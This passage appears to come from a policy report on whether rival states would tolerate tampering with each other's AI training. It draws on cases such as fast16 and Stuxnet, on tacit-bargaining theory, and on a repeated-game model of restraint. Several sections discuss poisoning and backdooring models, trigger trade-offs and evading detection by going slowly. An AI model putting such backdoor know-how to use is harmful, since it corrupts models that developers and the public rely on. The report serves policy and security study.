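The closest precedent is fast16, a program that corrupted scientific calculations without stopping them. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, described it publicly in April 2026 (*fast16*, 2026). The developers built the surviving copy in the summer of 2005, so fast16 escaped public notice for more than 20 years.

When engineers ran certain simulation software, the fast16 malware introduced small, consistent errors into the results. It also spread through the local network, so that an engineer who checked a result on another computer would get the same wrong answer. It did not spread if it found any of 18 security products that might have detected it.

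At first, nobody outside the operation knew what fast16 was for. SentinelLABS compared it with software from the period and found three likely targets: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models the movement of water. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) suggested that the attackers may have wanted engineers to overestimate the strength of a material, so that whatever they built from it would fail early.

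A month later, Symantec, another American security company, confirmed in *Fast16* that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and reported that it also targeted AUTODYN, a similar program. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding bomb. Symantec concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations.

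Researchers still disagree about what the engineers saw. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, fast16 made the pressure in the uranium core look too low, so that engineers would think a sound design had failed. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zero Day that this would have wasted time and lowered morale. He doubts that the false figures were ever used in real equipment. But Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or results that made no sense. In its test, the corrupted software showed the material compressing more than it should have, which doesn't quite match a false failure.

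The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. fast16 could corrupt up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, and that the attackers then adapted fast16 to it. If so, the attackers probably had continuing intelligence about what the engineers were using. A saboteur of AI training would also have to keep track of what the target was using, since developers often change their software and data.

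### Who made fast16, and who was the target?

The evidence that the United States or an ally made fast16 is circumstantial. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA). One tool included a list of other programs that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice about which ones to avoid. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew what fast16 was and didn't want its operators to interfere. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American.

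Albright thinks the target was Iran, based on the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed. Academic publications show that Iranians were using both simulation programs at the time. But he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the surviving copy of fast16. Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had resumed the work in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, using computer simulations.

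SentinelLABS also cites public reporting on Iran's use of LS-DYNA for nuclear weapons research. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a report on such modelling by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) focuses on the years after 2016.

No public evidence shows whether the victims ever found fast16 or how much time they lost, so the case can't show whether a state would tolerate this kind of sabotage.

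AI developers can test the model itself throughout training, whereas the engineers fast16 deceived, if Albright is right, had only simulations and no physical tests to compare them with. Developers can also use AI to analyse suspicious software. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the fast16 sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years, until he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, used AI to examine it.

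### A Chinese company calls it an attack

Antiy, a Chinese cybersecurity company, responded within days of the April disclosure. Its paper, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, classifies fast16 as a military operation and rejects the idea that it was intelligence work.

Antiy bases this argument on American military doctrine, which distinguishes between exploiting a network for intelligence and attacking it. Antiy reads the doctrine as counting data manipulation as an attack. An NSA framework also groups changing data with denying access and destroying equipment, and separates all three from monitoring and copying. American officials would find it awkward to reject a classification based on their own categories. However, "attack" in this doctrine describes a type of operation and doesn't mean an armed attack that would entitle the victim to use force.

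Antiy also treats corrupted results, which its English translation calls "inaccuracy", as a distinct form of attack. The victim's equipment keeps working, but people make bad decisions because they trust its output. Antiy had already applied the idea to time signals and 3D printers. The idea also fits both model sabotage and model subversion.

Some of Antiy's technical claims haven't held up well. It warned that fast16 could cause bridges and dams to collapse, but it wrote before Symantec had linked the program to nuclear simulations. It also said the changes were often too small to affect the first four or five digits of a result, whereas Symantec found much larger ones.

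Antiy argues more convincingly that an intruder who has broken into a network to spy can quickly use the same access to attack. The makers of fast16 would have needed detailed intelligence about their target before they could sabotage it. A break-in at an AI company could likewise be the first step towards tampering.

Antiy also accuses SentinelOne of waging psychological warfare for the United States by publishing its findings while Washington and Tehran were close to renewed war. The accusation rests on the timing and on SentinelOne's ties to the American government, neither of which shows that officials arranged the publication. Antiy recommends that China stay calm and improve its defences, and it doesn't call for retaliation. Antiy is a company, so its classification isn't Chinese government policy. But its response shows that someone can regard corrupted results as a military attack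 and still recommend a response that would count as tolerance.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant where thousands of these fast-spinning machines enrich uranium. Zero Day attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel and reports that a Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007.

The attackers initially tried to keep the damage inconspicuous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that an early version closed valves in six of the 18 centrifuge groups in one section of the plant while hiding the attack from the operators. This could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to arouse suspicion. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes this later attack as much simpler and argues that the attackers had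 become less careful about secrecy.

Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It came to light in 2010, after it had spread beyond Natanz and caused other computers to crash.

It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, even though international inspectors visited regularly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, and officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, so Iran lost slightly more in a few months than it might normally lose in a year. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but couldn't rule out poor manufacturing.

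The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same months. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran overall.

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed. Albright and colleagues noted that the centrifuges were producing far less than their designers intended. A later report from their institute, quoted in Dawn, concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but not the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran kept installing centrifuges and could replace broken ones quickly. A fast-growing AI developer could make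 up for lost computing power in much the same way.

### What Iran said and did

Iran admitted that it had been attacked but played down the damage. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but claimed that Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm. Six days later, news agencies quoted President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as admitting that the attackers had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

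*A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, calls even this admission out of character for a government that normally revealed little about its nuclear programme. In February 2011 Iranian state television reported that the country's scientists had neutralised the malware, according to Trend's *Iran neutralizes nuclear malware* (2011). Iran had a reason to play down the damage, whatever its extent, because admitting more would have shown the attackers what worked.

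The discovery may have caused further delays. Zero Day argues that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. Iran also briefly stopped enriching uranium at Natanz in November 2010, but Albright and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did so to repair damage or to remove Stuxnet.

Neither Iran nor any other state publicly described Stuxnet as a use of force, according to Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. But Iran may have retaliated. From late 2011 to 2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks. American officials also blamed Iran for malware that erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil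 company, in August 2012.

If Iran launched these attacks because of Stuxnet, it did not tolerate the sabotage in the sense used here, since the banks and oil companies it attacked had no connection to centrifuges. But Iran had other motives. Western governments were tightening sanctions on its banks and oil exports, and in April 2012 someone had used data-erasing malware against its oil ministry. The timing alone can't show which grievance mattered most.

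Iran responded more openly to a sabotage operation it could not hide. In April 2021 a power failure stopped centrifuges at Natanz. Corn and Jensen attribute it to Israel, though accounts differ on whether the saboteurs used explosives or a cyberattack. Iran blamed Israel and promised revenge. Within days it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet, a step that brought it closer to the material for a bomb. By then Iran had more centrifuges and more experience, so the sabotage's visibility may not be the only reason for the stronger response.

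### Soviet technology and North Korean missiles

The CIA's use of the Farewell dossier resembles recent American advice to spoil the answers that Chinese companies collect from American models. In the early 1980s a Soviet intelligence officer, whom the French codenamed Farewell, gave France documents showing how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. The CIA then arranged for Soviet agents to obtain faulty goods and designs.

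Thomas Reed, a former White House official, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the goods included software that later caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. Corn and Jensen repeat the pipeline story as fact, but the evidence for it is poor. Gus Weiss, who helped plan the operation, had earlier described faulty computer chips, turbines and factory plans without mentioning an explosion. A former Soviet intelligence officer denied that sabotage had caused one, and Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no reports from the time that confirmed it.

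The wider operation is easier to believe than the explosion, but it gives little evidence of how the Soviet government would have responded if it had known. If Soviet officials discovered the faulty goods, complaining publicly would have meant admitting that their agents had been stealing technology. A Chinese company that had secretly copied an American model might stay silent about spoiled answers for the same reason.

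It is also uncertain whether the United States sabotaged North Korea's missiles. Corn and Jensen say only that it may have interfered with them. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme in 2014. Several North Korean missiles had failed soon after launch, but new missiles often fail for ordinary reasons, and outsiders couldn't examine the wreckage. North Korea kept testing and launched its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, so any sabotage didn't stop the programme.

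The table compares the cases. "None known" means only that no response has become public.

| Case | Secrecy | Damage | Discovery | Attribution | Victim's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | More than 20 years | Unknown | Security researchers, 2026 | United States or an ally suspected | None known |
| Stuxnet | About three years | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Spread beyond Natanz, 2010 | United States and Israel | Played it down; may have retaliated later |
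| Natanz power failure | Effect visible at once | Centrifuges stopped | Immediate, 2021 | Israel | Promised revenge; raised enrichment to 60% |
| Farewell | Until participants wrote about it | Faulty equipment; explosion disputed | Accounts by former officials | United States | None known |
| North Korean missiles | Until press reports | Failed tests, cause uncertain | Press reports, 2017 | United States, according to the press | Continued testing |

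### How far these cases apply to AI

Only the two Natanz cases provide much evidence about tolerance, because they are the only ones in which the victim clearly knew about the sabotage and publicly blamed someone. Iran was the victim in both, so they can't establish how states in general behave. The other three cases show that outsiders rarely see how a victim reacts.

Several of the victims also had something to hide. A government that complained about fast16 would have had to explain why its engineers were simulating nuclear explosions. Albright and colleagues noted that Iran had built Natanz with illegally obtained equipment and was running it in defiance of United Nations resolutions. A country whose companies build AI models openly and legally could complain without admitting to anything similar, and other governments might be more sympathetic.

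The saboteurs mostly chose weaker opponents. Iran and North Korea could not match the United States in a wider conflict, so their restraint may have had little to do with accepting the sabotage. The Soviet Union was strong enough to retaliate, but nobody has shown that its leaders knew they had been deceived.

Restraint didn't protect Iran from worse attacks. By 2026 the United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear sites, and NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* described the secret sabotage as a largely invisible war alongside one with bombs and blockades. The sabotage may not have caused the bombing, since the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme had never ended. But a government deciding how to respond to a poisoned model could see Iran's experience as a warning against leaving the first attack unanswered.

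The United States and China are much more evenly matched than the United States and Iran were. Either could retaliate by tampering with the other's models, whereas Iran had no comparable way to damage American nuclear research.

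## How do rival states reach limits they never negotiate?

Governments can settle on limits without discussing them, by watching what the other side does and doesn't do. Scholars call this tacit bargaining. It helps explain several limits that held in wartime, but in those cases each side could see whether the other was keeping to them. The victim of a well-hidden backdoor may not detect it, so rivals would find it much harder to reach limits on tampering through tacit bargaining.

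### Why some limits are easier to settle on

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory of tacit bargaining during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) began with people who want the same thing but can't communicate. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if neither had been told the time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it.

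Focal points also worked when people's interests conflicted. In one game, two players won money only if both picked heads or both picked tails. Heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position picked heads. So did 15 of the 22 in B's position, even though matching on tails would have paid them more, because they expected A to pick heads.

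In another game, two commanders had to choose where to station their troops without consulting each other, and they would clash unless they chose the same line. Most players drew the line along a river, and the 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines.

The games suggested where governments might find limits both could accept, though Schelling admitted that the sample was unscientific, and people playing for imaginary stakes may not behave like governments. Schelling argued that tacit agreements need limits of kind, which separate one sort of act from another, rather than limits of degree, because nothing marks one point on a sliding scale as the place to stop. A bargainer who lowers a demand from 60% to 50% can hold there, but if the demand falls to 49%, the other side will expect further retreats.

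One of Schelling's main examples was poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies didn't use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have tried to allow gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but each would have had to guess which exceptions the other had in mind, while "no gas" was clear without explanation. Japan did use gas against China, which couldn't reply in kind, so the limit depended on the threat of retaliation as well as on its simplicity.

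Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, which applies the same reasoning to the Korean War. The United States used no nuclear weapons and didn't bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its opponents didn't bomb American bases in Japan. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they could. Schelling thought a limit that allowed a few nuclear weapons would have been unstable, because nobody could explain why ten were acceptable and eleven were not.

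Schelling thought the theory could show where to look for such limits, but not how likely rivals were to find them. A focal point may also favour one side, as it did in the coin game.

For AI training, the clearest limit of kind would allow copying but forbid altering. Spies could read a rival's training data or steal its weights, but they couldn't change either. Other possible limits are weaker:

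- **A limit on the damage.** Two states might accept sabotage that wastes no more than 1% of a rival's computing power. But the victim would struggle to measure the loss, and 2% would seem only slightly worse.
- **Sabotage but no subversion.** This is a limit of kind, but a victim may not be able to tell which it has suffered. A model that writes insecure code could be the result of either.
- **Military models only.** Armed forces often adapt models that civilians also use, so an attacker couldn't easily poison one without the other.

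Early cases could decide whether a line between copying and altering becomes a focal point. Schelling argued that using nuclear weapons in Korea would have made people expect their use in later wars, and that each year without their use strengthened the precedent. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* adds that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones. But a rule against altering would have exceptions from the start, because states have already used fast16 and Stuxnet to alter one another's scientific software and industrial equipment, and American agencies now advise developers to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

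Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, asks what the Cold War experience with nuclear weapons can teach about newer technologies. One lesson may not carry over to tampering. The other side would have noticed any use of a nuclear weapon in Korea, but a state could secretly break a rule against tampering for years.

### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Some secret acts are visible to the rival and hidden only from the public. Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, argues that leaders sometimes hide their part in a foreign war to keep it from spreading. A rival that discovers their involvement may help conceal it for the same reason.

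During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953 and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence soon found out, but the government chose not to tell the public.

Carson gives two reasons for this kind of silence. Publicity would have strengthened hawks, who might have demanded a wider war. Secrecy also gave the United States evidence of Soviet intentions, because a government that takes care to hide its role probably wants the fighting to stay limited. This can work even after the press has exposed an operation, as long as the government responsible does not acknowledge it.

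In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler noted that Carson's theory correctly explained 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. But he suspected that the theory held because the great powers could accept losing those wars. He doubted that they would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan, where the stakes would be much higher.

The most serious objection to applying Carson's theory to AI is that the stakes may be too high for states to overlook tampering. A government might quietly overlook a slightly biased chatbot, but it would find a poisoned frontier model much harder to overlook if it believed that AI would decide which country led the world.

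Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, pointed out that silence is risky for democratic leaders. They may look weak if the public thinks they are doing nothing, and news of a cover-up could leak. Carson agreed that secret action can look like inaction, but suggested that leaders could reassure hawkish legislators in closed briefings. An American president who discovered a poisoned model might likewise brief a few members of Congress on the government's secret response.

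Silence would be harder to maintain than it was in Korea, because governments often aren't the first to discover tampering. Security companies found fast16 and published their findings. Companies and universities also test foreign models and have commercial or academic reasons to publish. Weeks noted that, in Carson's account, leaders are more likely to stay silent when nobody else reveals the secret. The poisoning of a private military model would therefore be easier to hide than the poisoning of a model that millions of people can download and examine.

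### Competition below the level of armed attack

In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), the American scholars Fischerkeller and Harknett proposed tacit bargaining as a way for states to develop rules for cyberspace. They call the resulting relationship "agreed competition" and describe it in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019). They took the idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle", in which enemies accept some limits without necessarily sharing a full understanding of them.

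Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states compete constantly in cyberspace but have tacitly accepted an upper boundary, avoiding operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack. Because computer networks connect everyone, a state can make large gains over time from many small operations, without going to war. Fischerkeller and Harknett therefore expect most competition to stay below the boundary.

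Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to learn through repeated contact what each will accept. They favour "persistent engagement", an American strategy of continually confronting hostile hackers instead of waiting to respond to an attack. They don't claim that states have agreed on how to behave below the threshold of armed attack. The United States hasn't accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in its elections, though both fall below that threshold.

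Most tampering with AI training would fall below the upper boundary because it destroys nothing and injures nobody directly. The theory therefore suggests that a poisoned model probably wouldn't start a war, but not that the victim would accept the poisoning. A backdoor might still cross the boundary, possibly years after the attacker planted it, if it caused weapons to fail or hospitals to make fatal errors.

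The theory's critics question whether the boundary will last. According to one assessment in Lawfare, an American publication on national security and law, persistent engagement depends on the assumption that escalation risk is low. Another warns that the restraint of the first three decades of constant contact may not survive a growing number of crises. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves note that a declining power might deliberately escalate if its rivals kept winning below the boundary. A country losing an AI race could be in that position.

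Secrecy may be a more basic problem for AI training. Maschmeyer (2020) argues in *Persistent Engagement Neglects Secrecy at Its Peril* that success against an adversary takes skilful secrecy as well as persistence. If a state poisons a rival's data without being detected, the rival has nothing to respond to, so neither state learns what the other will accept. If the operation is discovered five years later, the victim may treat it as a sudden provocation, while the attacker may regard it as an old practice that nobody had objected to.

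An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, suggests that the fait accompli describes most state behaviour in cyberspace better than threats do. In a fait accompli, a state takes what it wants and leaves its rival to accept the loss or escalate. Poisoning a rival's model resembles a fait accompli, except that the rival doesn't know it has a choice until it discovers the poison.

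### Is tampering ordinary intelligence work?

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent a year at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, reaches a similar prediction from the history of spying. His *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) argues that most state hacking has little to do with war. Rival intelligence services gather information and try to use it. They also undermine each other's institutions, sabotage each other's capabilities and place assets where they might be useful in a conflict.

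Rovner considers deterrence mostly irrelevant to this contest, because no threat will stop a rival from collecting information. He thinks states might tacitly tolerate one another's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, where threats of retaliation are credible because the response would be so fierce.

In a later essay for Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, Rovner lists corrupting a rival's data among the tasks of intelligence services. That seems to include poisoning a training dataset. The roundtable's editors point out that if state hacking is just a new form of intelligence work, states may not need new rules for it, because long practice has already set the rules.

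But the essay describes the purpose of sabotage as disabling the rival's intelligence capabilities, which is narrower than Rovner's description in 2019. Poisoning a model that a spy agency uses to sort intercepted messages would fit the essay's description, but poisoning a commercial model used by schools and hospitals would not. The victim of the commercial attack would have less reason to treat it as part of a contest between spies.

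Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and Cyber Command, objected in the same roundtable that the scale of cyber operations makes them different in nature from traditional intelligence work, and Fischerkeller and Harknett agreed. The objection applies strongly to AI, since a single operation against a widely used model could affect many millions of people, while an agent who slipped false papers into a ministry's files could mislead only the people who read them.

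A 2021 article in War on the Rocks also separates spying from covert action. The SolarWinds break-in was a spying operation carried out through a software supplier, and the article suggests responding to it mainly by strengthening defences. For election meddling, it suggests sending the other side some kind of signal. Tampering with AI training belongs with election meddling in this scheme, because both change something in the target country.

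Rovner's examples also give limited support to the idea that equals would tolerate sabotage. The cases of actual or suspected sabotage he lists involve Iran, Saudi Arabia and North Korea. He thought the great powers had only prepared to sabotage each other, possibly because going further was too risky.

### Can a state have speed, force and control at once?

*Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that cyber operations are less powerful than many strategists fear. These operations exploit other people's systems, which forces attackers to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the system, so the effects are likely to be weaker or less predictable. A more intense effect takes longer to prepare and is more likely to escape the attacker's control or expose the operation. Keeping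 tight control also takes time and restricts what the attacker can attempt.

Poisoning experiments show some of these trade-offs, although none was designed to test the theory. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the everyday trigger worked far more often than the rare one, but the attacker couldn't control when it appeared. Syros and colleagues' backdoor was reliable and precisely targeted, but a state using their method would have to publish the model and wait for the target to adopt it.

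Fischerkeller and Harknett's argument about small gains points to a weakness in Maschmeyer's conclusion, because a slow, mild operation can still matter if a state repeats it for years. AI could also weaken the trade-off by helping attackers study a target more quickly. Even so, Maschmeyer's theory gives states a reason to expect less from tampering than the most successful laboratory results suggest, and lower expectations make it easier for them to refrain.

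### Punishing what a victim can see

Schelling argued that a state should tie its threats to acts that can be seen. If the forbidden act is invisible, the state can sometimes punish a visible step towards it. A police force that can't catch people using weapons might penalise carrying them. Schelling suggested protecting a dog from someone who wants to kick it by imposing a small punishment for each step towards the dog.

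Victims can sometimes observe foreign intrusions into systems that store training data or weights, as well as attempts to recruit engineers who work on data filters. A government that wanted to prevent tampering could therefore threaten to punish both, whether or not the intruders had altered anything.

But spies take the same steps. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that a network's operator often can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. A state that punished every break-in as tampering would have to stop tolerating espionage, which it probably practises itself. A narrower rule might cover only systems from which an intruder could alter a training run. To follow it, the rival would have to know where those systems were, and spying on them might be the only way to find out.

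Schelling also noted that people sometimes base a bargain on results when they can't observe behaviour. Someone who buys votes in a secret ballot, for example, can agree to pay only if the candidate wins. Similarly, a state could hold its rival responsible whenever one of the state's own important models turned out to be corrupted. But models go wrong for many reasons besides tampering, so the state would often punish a rival that had done nothing.

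An attacker could also escape punishment by going slowly. Schelling warned that someone facing a single large threat can commit the forbidden act in small steps, none dramatic enough to trigger the punishment. A state might begin by posting slanted comments on public websites, then plant a harmless test backdoor, and only later try something dangerous.

### How much temptation can restraint withstand?

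Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating now would destroy the chance of valuable agreements later. A simple repeated game shows how this restraint depends on what the victim of cheating can see.

Suppose two states are refraining from tampering with each other's AI. Mutual restraint is worth *c* per round (perhaps a year) to one of them, because its models are safer and it spends less on protecting them. That state values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, and would gain *g* immediately by tampering once. If the rival blames the state for tampering, the rival permanently abandons restraint, and the state loses *c* in every later round. The rival blames the state with probability *p* if the state has tampered and *q* if it has not.

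Let *V* be the total value of continuing to refrain. The state receives *c* now, and the arrangement survives to the next round with probability 1 − *q*. So *V* = *c* + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives:

*V* = *c* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))

If the state tampers once and then goes back to refraining, it receives *c* + *g* now, and the arrangement survives with probability 1 − *p*. Its total is *c* + *g* + *d*(1 − *p*)*V*. Refraining is at least as good when:

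*g* ≤ *d*(*p* − *q*)*V*

The table shows the largest temptation a state would resist when *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. A value of 4.5 means the state would refrain unless tampering were worth more than 4.5 rounds of restraint.

| Chance that tampering is punished (*p*) | No false blame (*q* = 0) | 5% false blame per round | 10% false blame per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
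| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

When *p* is 50%, a 5% chance of false blame per round cuts the limit from 4.5 to about 2.8. False blame weakens restraint because the state gains less from staying innocent and because the arrangement may soon collapse anyway. Even if the state never tampers, the arrangement has only a 60% chance of lasting ten rounds.

When *p* equals *q*, a guilty state is no more likely to be punished than an innocent one, so the threat of punishment gives states no reason to refrain from tampering. A perfect backdoor would make *p* equal *q*. The victim might still become suspicious after a strange answer or a failed training run, but it would be just as suspicious if the rival had done nothing.

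Real backdoors are imperfect, so *p* is probably higher than *q*. If victims identify the culprit in 15% of operations, as in the earlier illustration, *p* would be only 15% even if they punished every culprit they identified. States could then resist a temptation of up to 1.35 if there were no false blame, but only up to about 0.6 if *q* were 5%.

Restraint also depends on how much leaders care about the future. With *p* at 50% and no false blame, lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the limit from 4.5 to 0.5. A government that expected one country to win a lasting lead in AI within a few years might value later cooperation very little. It would probably also expect to gain more from tampering, which would weaken restraint further.

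Permanent punishment is a harsh response to what may be a mistake. Suppose instead that the rival suspends its restraint for five rounds. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 5%, the value of the arrangement to an innocent state rises from 6.9 to 8.4. But the limit falls from 2.8 to 1.4, because a guilty state also gets a second chance. Better evidence would help more than harsher punishment, since it can both raise *p* and lower *q*.

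The game leaves out some difficulties. It follows only one state's calculation, although either state could be falsely blamed. It also assumes that the rival is willing to punish, even though punishment may hurt the rival too. And leaders would have to guess *p* and *q*, so a state that wrongly believed its backdoor was undetectable might tamper when the true values made restraint the better choice.

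### Silence from ignorance and silence by choice

Restraint can fail because victims can't detect tampering or because they detect it and choose not to punish it. Leaving aside false blame, *p* is the chance that the victim discovers the tampering and identifies the culprit, multiplied by the chance that it then punishes. If a victim identifies the culprit 10% of the time and always punishes, *p* is 10%. It is also 10% if the victim identifies the culprit 90% of the time but punishes in only one in nine of those cases.

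The attacker has the same incentive to tamper in both situations, and outsiders would see much the same silence from both victims. But only the second victim is tolerating the tampering, so the attacker would be wrong to treat the first victim's silence as permission.

Better detection would help show whether victims had stayed silent out of ignorance or by choice. If they hadn't known about the tampering, new methods for finding backdoors or tracing poisoned data would lead to more accusations and retaliation, and attackers might become more cautious. If they had chosen silence, as the United States did over the Soviet airmen in Korea, little would change in public, because governments would learn more about what their rivals were doing and still tolerate it.

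## Which cyber operations do states accept, and which do they punish?

States mostly accept the theft of one another's government secrets. They more often punish operations that steal trade secrets for companies, damage bystanders or spread through a supplier that thousands of customers trust. But a government that needs its rival's cooperation on trade may leave even a huge intrusion unpunished. Most well-documented victims are American, so the evidence is much better for the United States than for other countries.

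Punishment here means any penalty a government openly imposes, such as criminal charges, sanctions or expulsions. Many of these penalties are mild enough to count as tolerance too.

### Government records

In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce. The hackers copied the records of about 22 million people. Boing Boing's *After OPM hack, CIA pulls agents from Beijing for their safety* (2015) lists fingerprints, criminal records and the names of relatives and lovers among the stolen data.

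James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) breach but sounded almost admiring. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he said, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, considered the records a legitimate target. He said he "would not have thought twice" about taking the Chinese equivalent (Wittes 2015, *Michael Hayden*).

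Akin Gump's *OPM and Where The Lines Are* (2015) points out that in the same week Clapper saluted the Chinese, Vice President Joe Biden and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew condemned governments that steal from companies. Clapper later drew the same distinction between spying on governments and stealing from companies before a Senate committee. Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* reports that he more or less advised against retaliation, since the United States had done much the same to China.

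Clapper and Hayden had run spying operations themselves, and their agencies would have lost the most from a rule against this kind of theft. But the Obama administration never openly punished China for the breach.

### Trade secrets and the Obama–Xi understanding

The same administration was much less forgiving about theft from companies. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other firms. According to news reports, officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies by the summer of 2015. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* describes how China then sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

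On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted almost the same wording two months later.

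Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, argues that both leaders tacitly accepted that hacking for national security would continue. Their written agreement ruled out only theft for commercial advantage. They left the line between the two vague, which mattered because an airline and an air force can use the same technology. When hackers stole navigation technology, investigators couldn't classify the theft without knowing who would use it.

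Chinese break-ins became less common. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall over two years, citing a study by the American security company FireEye. That study, *Redline Drawn* (2016), covers 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups with suspected links to China. Of these, 182 were on American networks.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, so the understanding can't have started it. The charges against the five officers came that May, and Xi was tightening control over the army's hackers at about the same time. FireEye partly credits both, along with public exposure of Chinese hacking, and the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Thirteen groups kept breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the summit.

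Part of the decline in detected hacking may also have come from hackers hiding better rather than stopping. Segal and Laskai think China may have moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilful operators in its security ministry. Some hackers may also have changed targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a Russian security company's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in early 2016.

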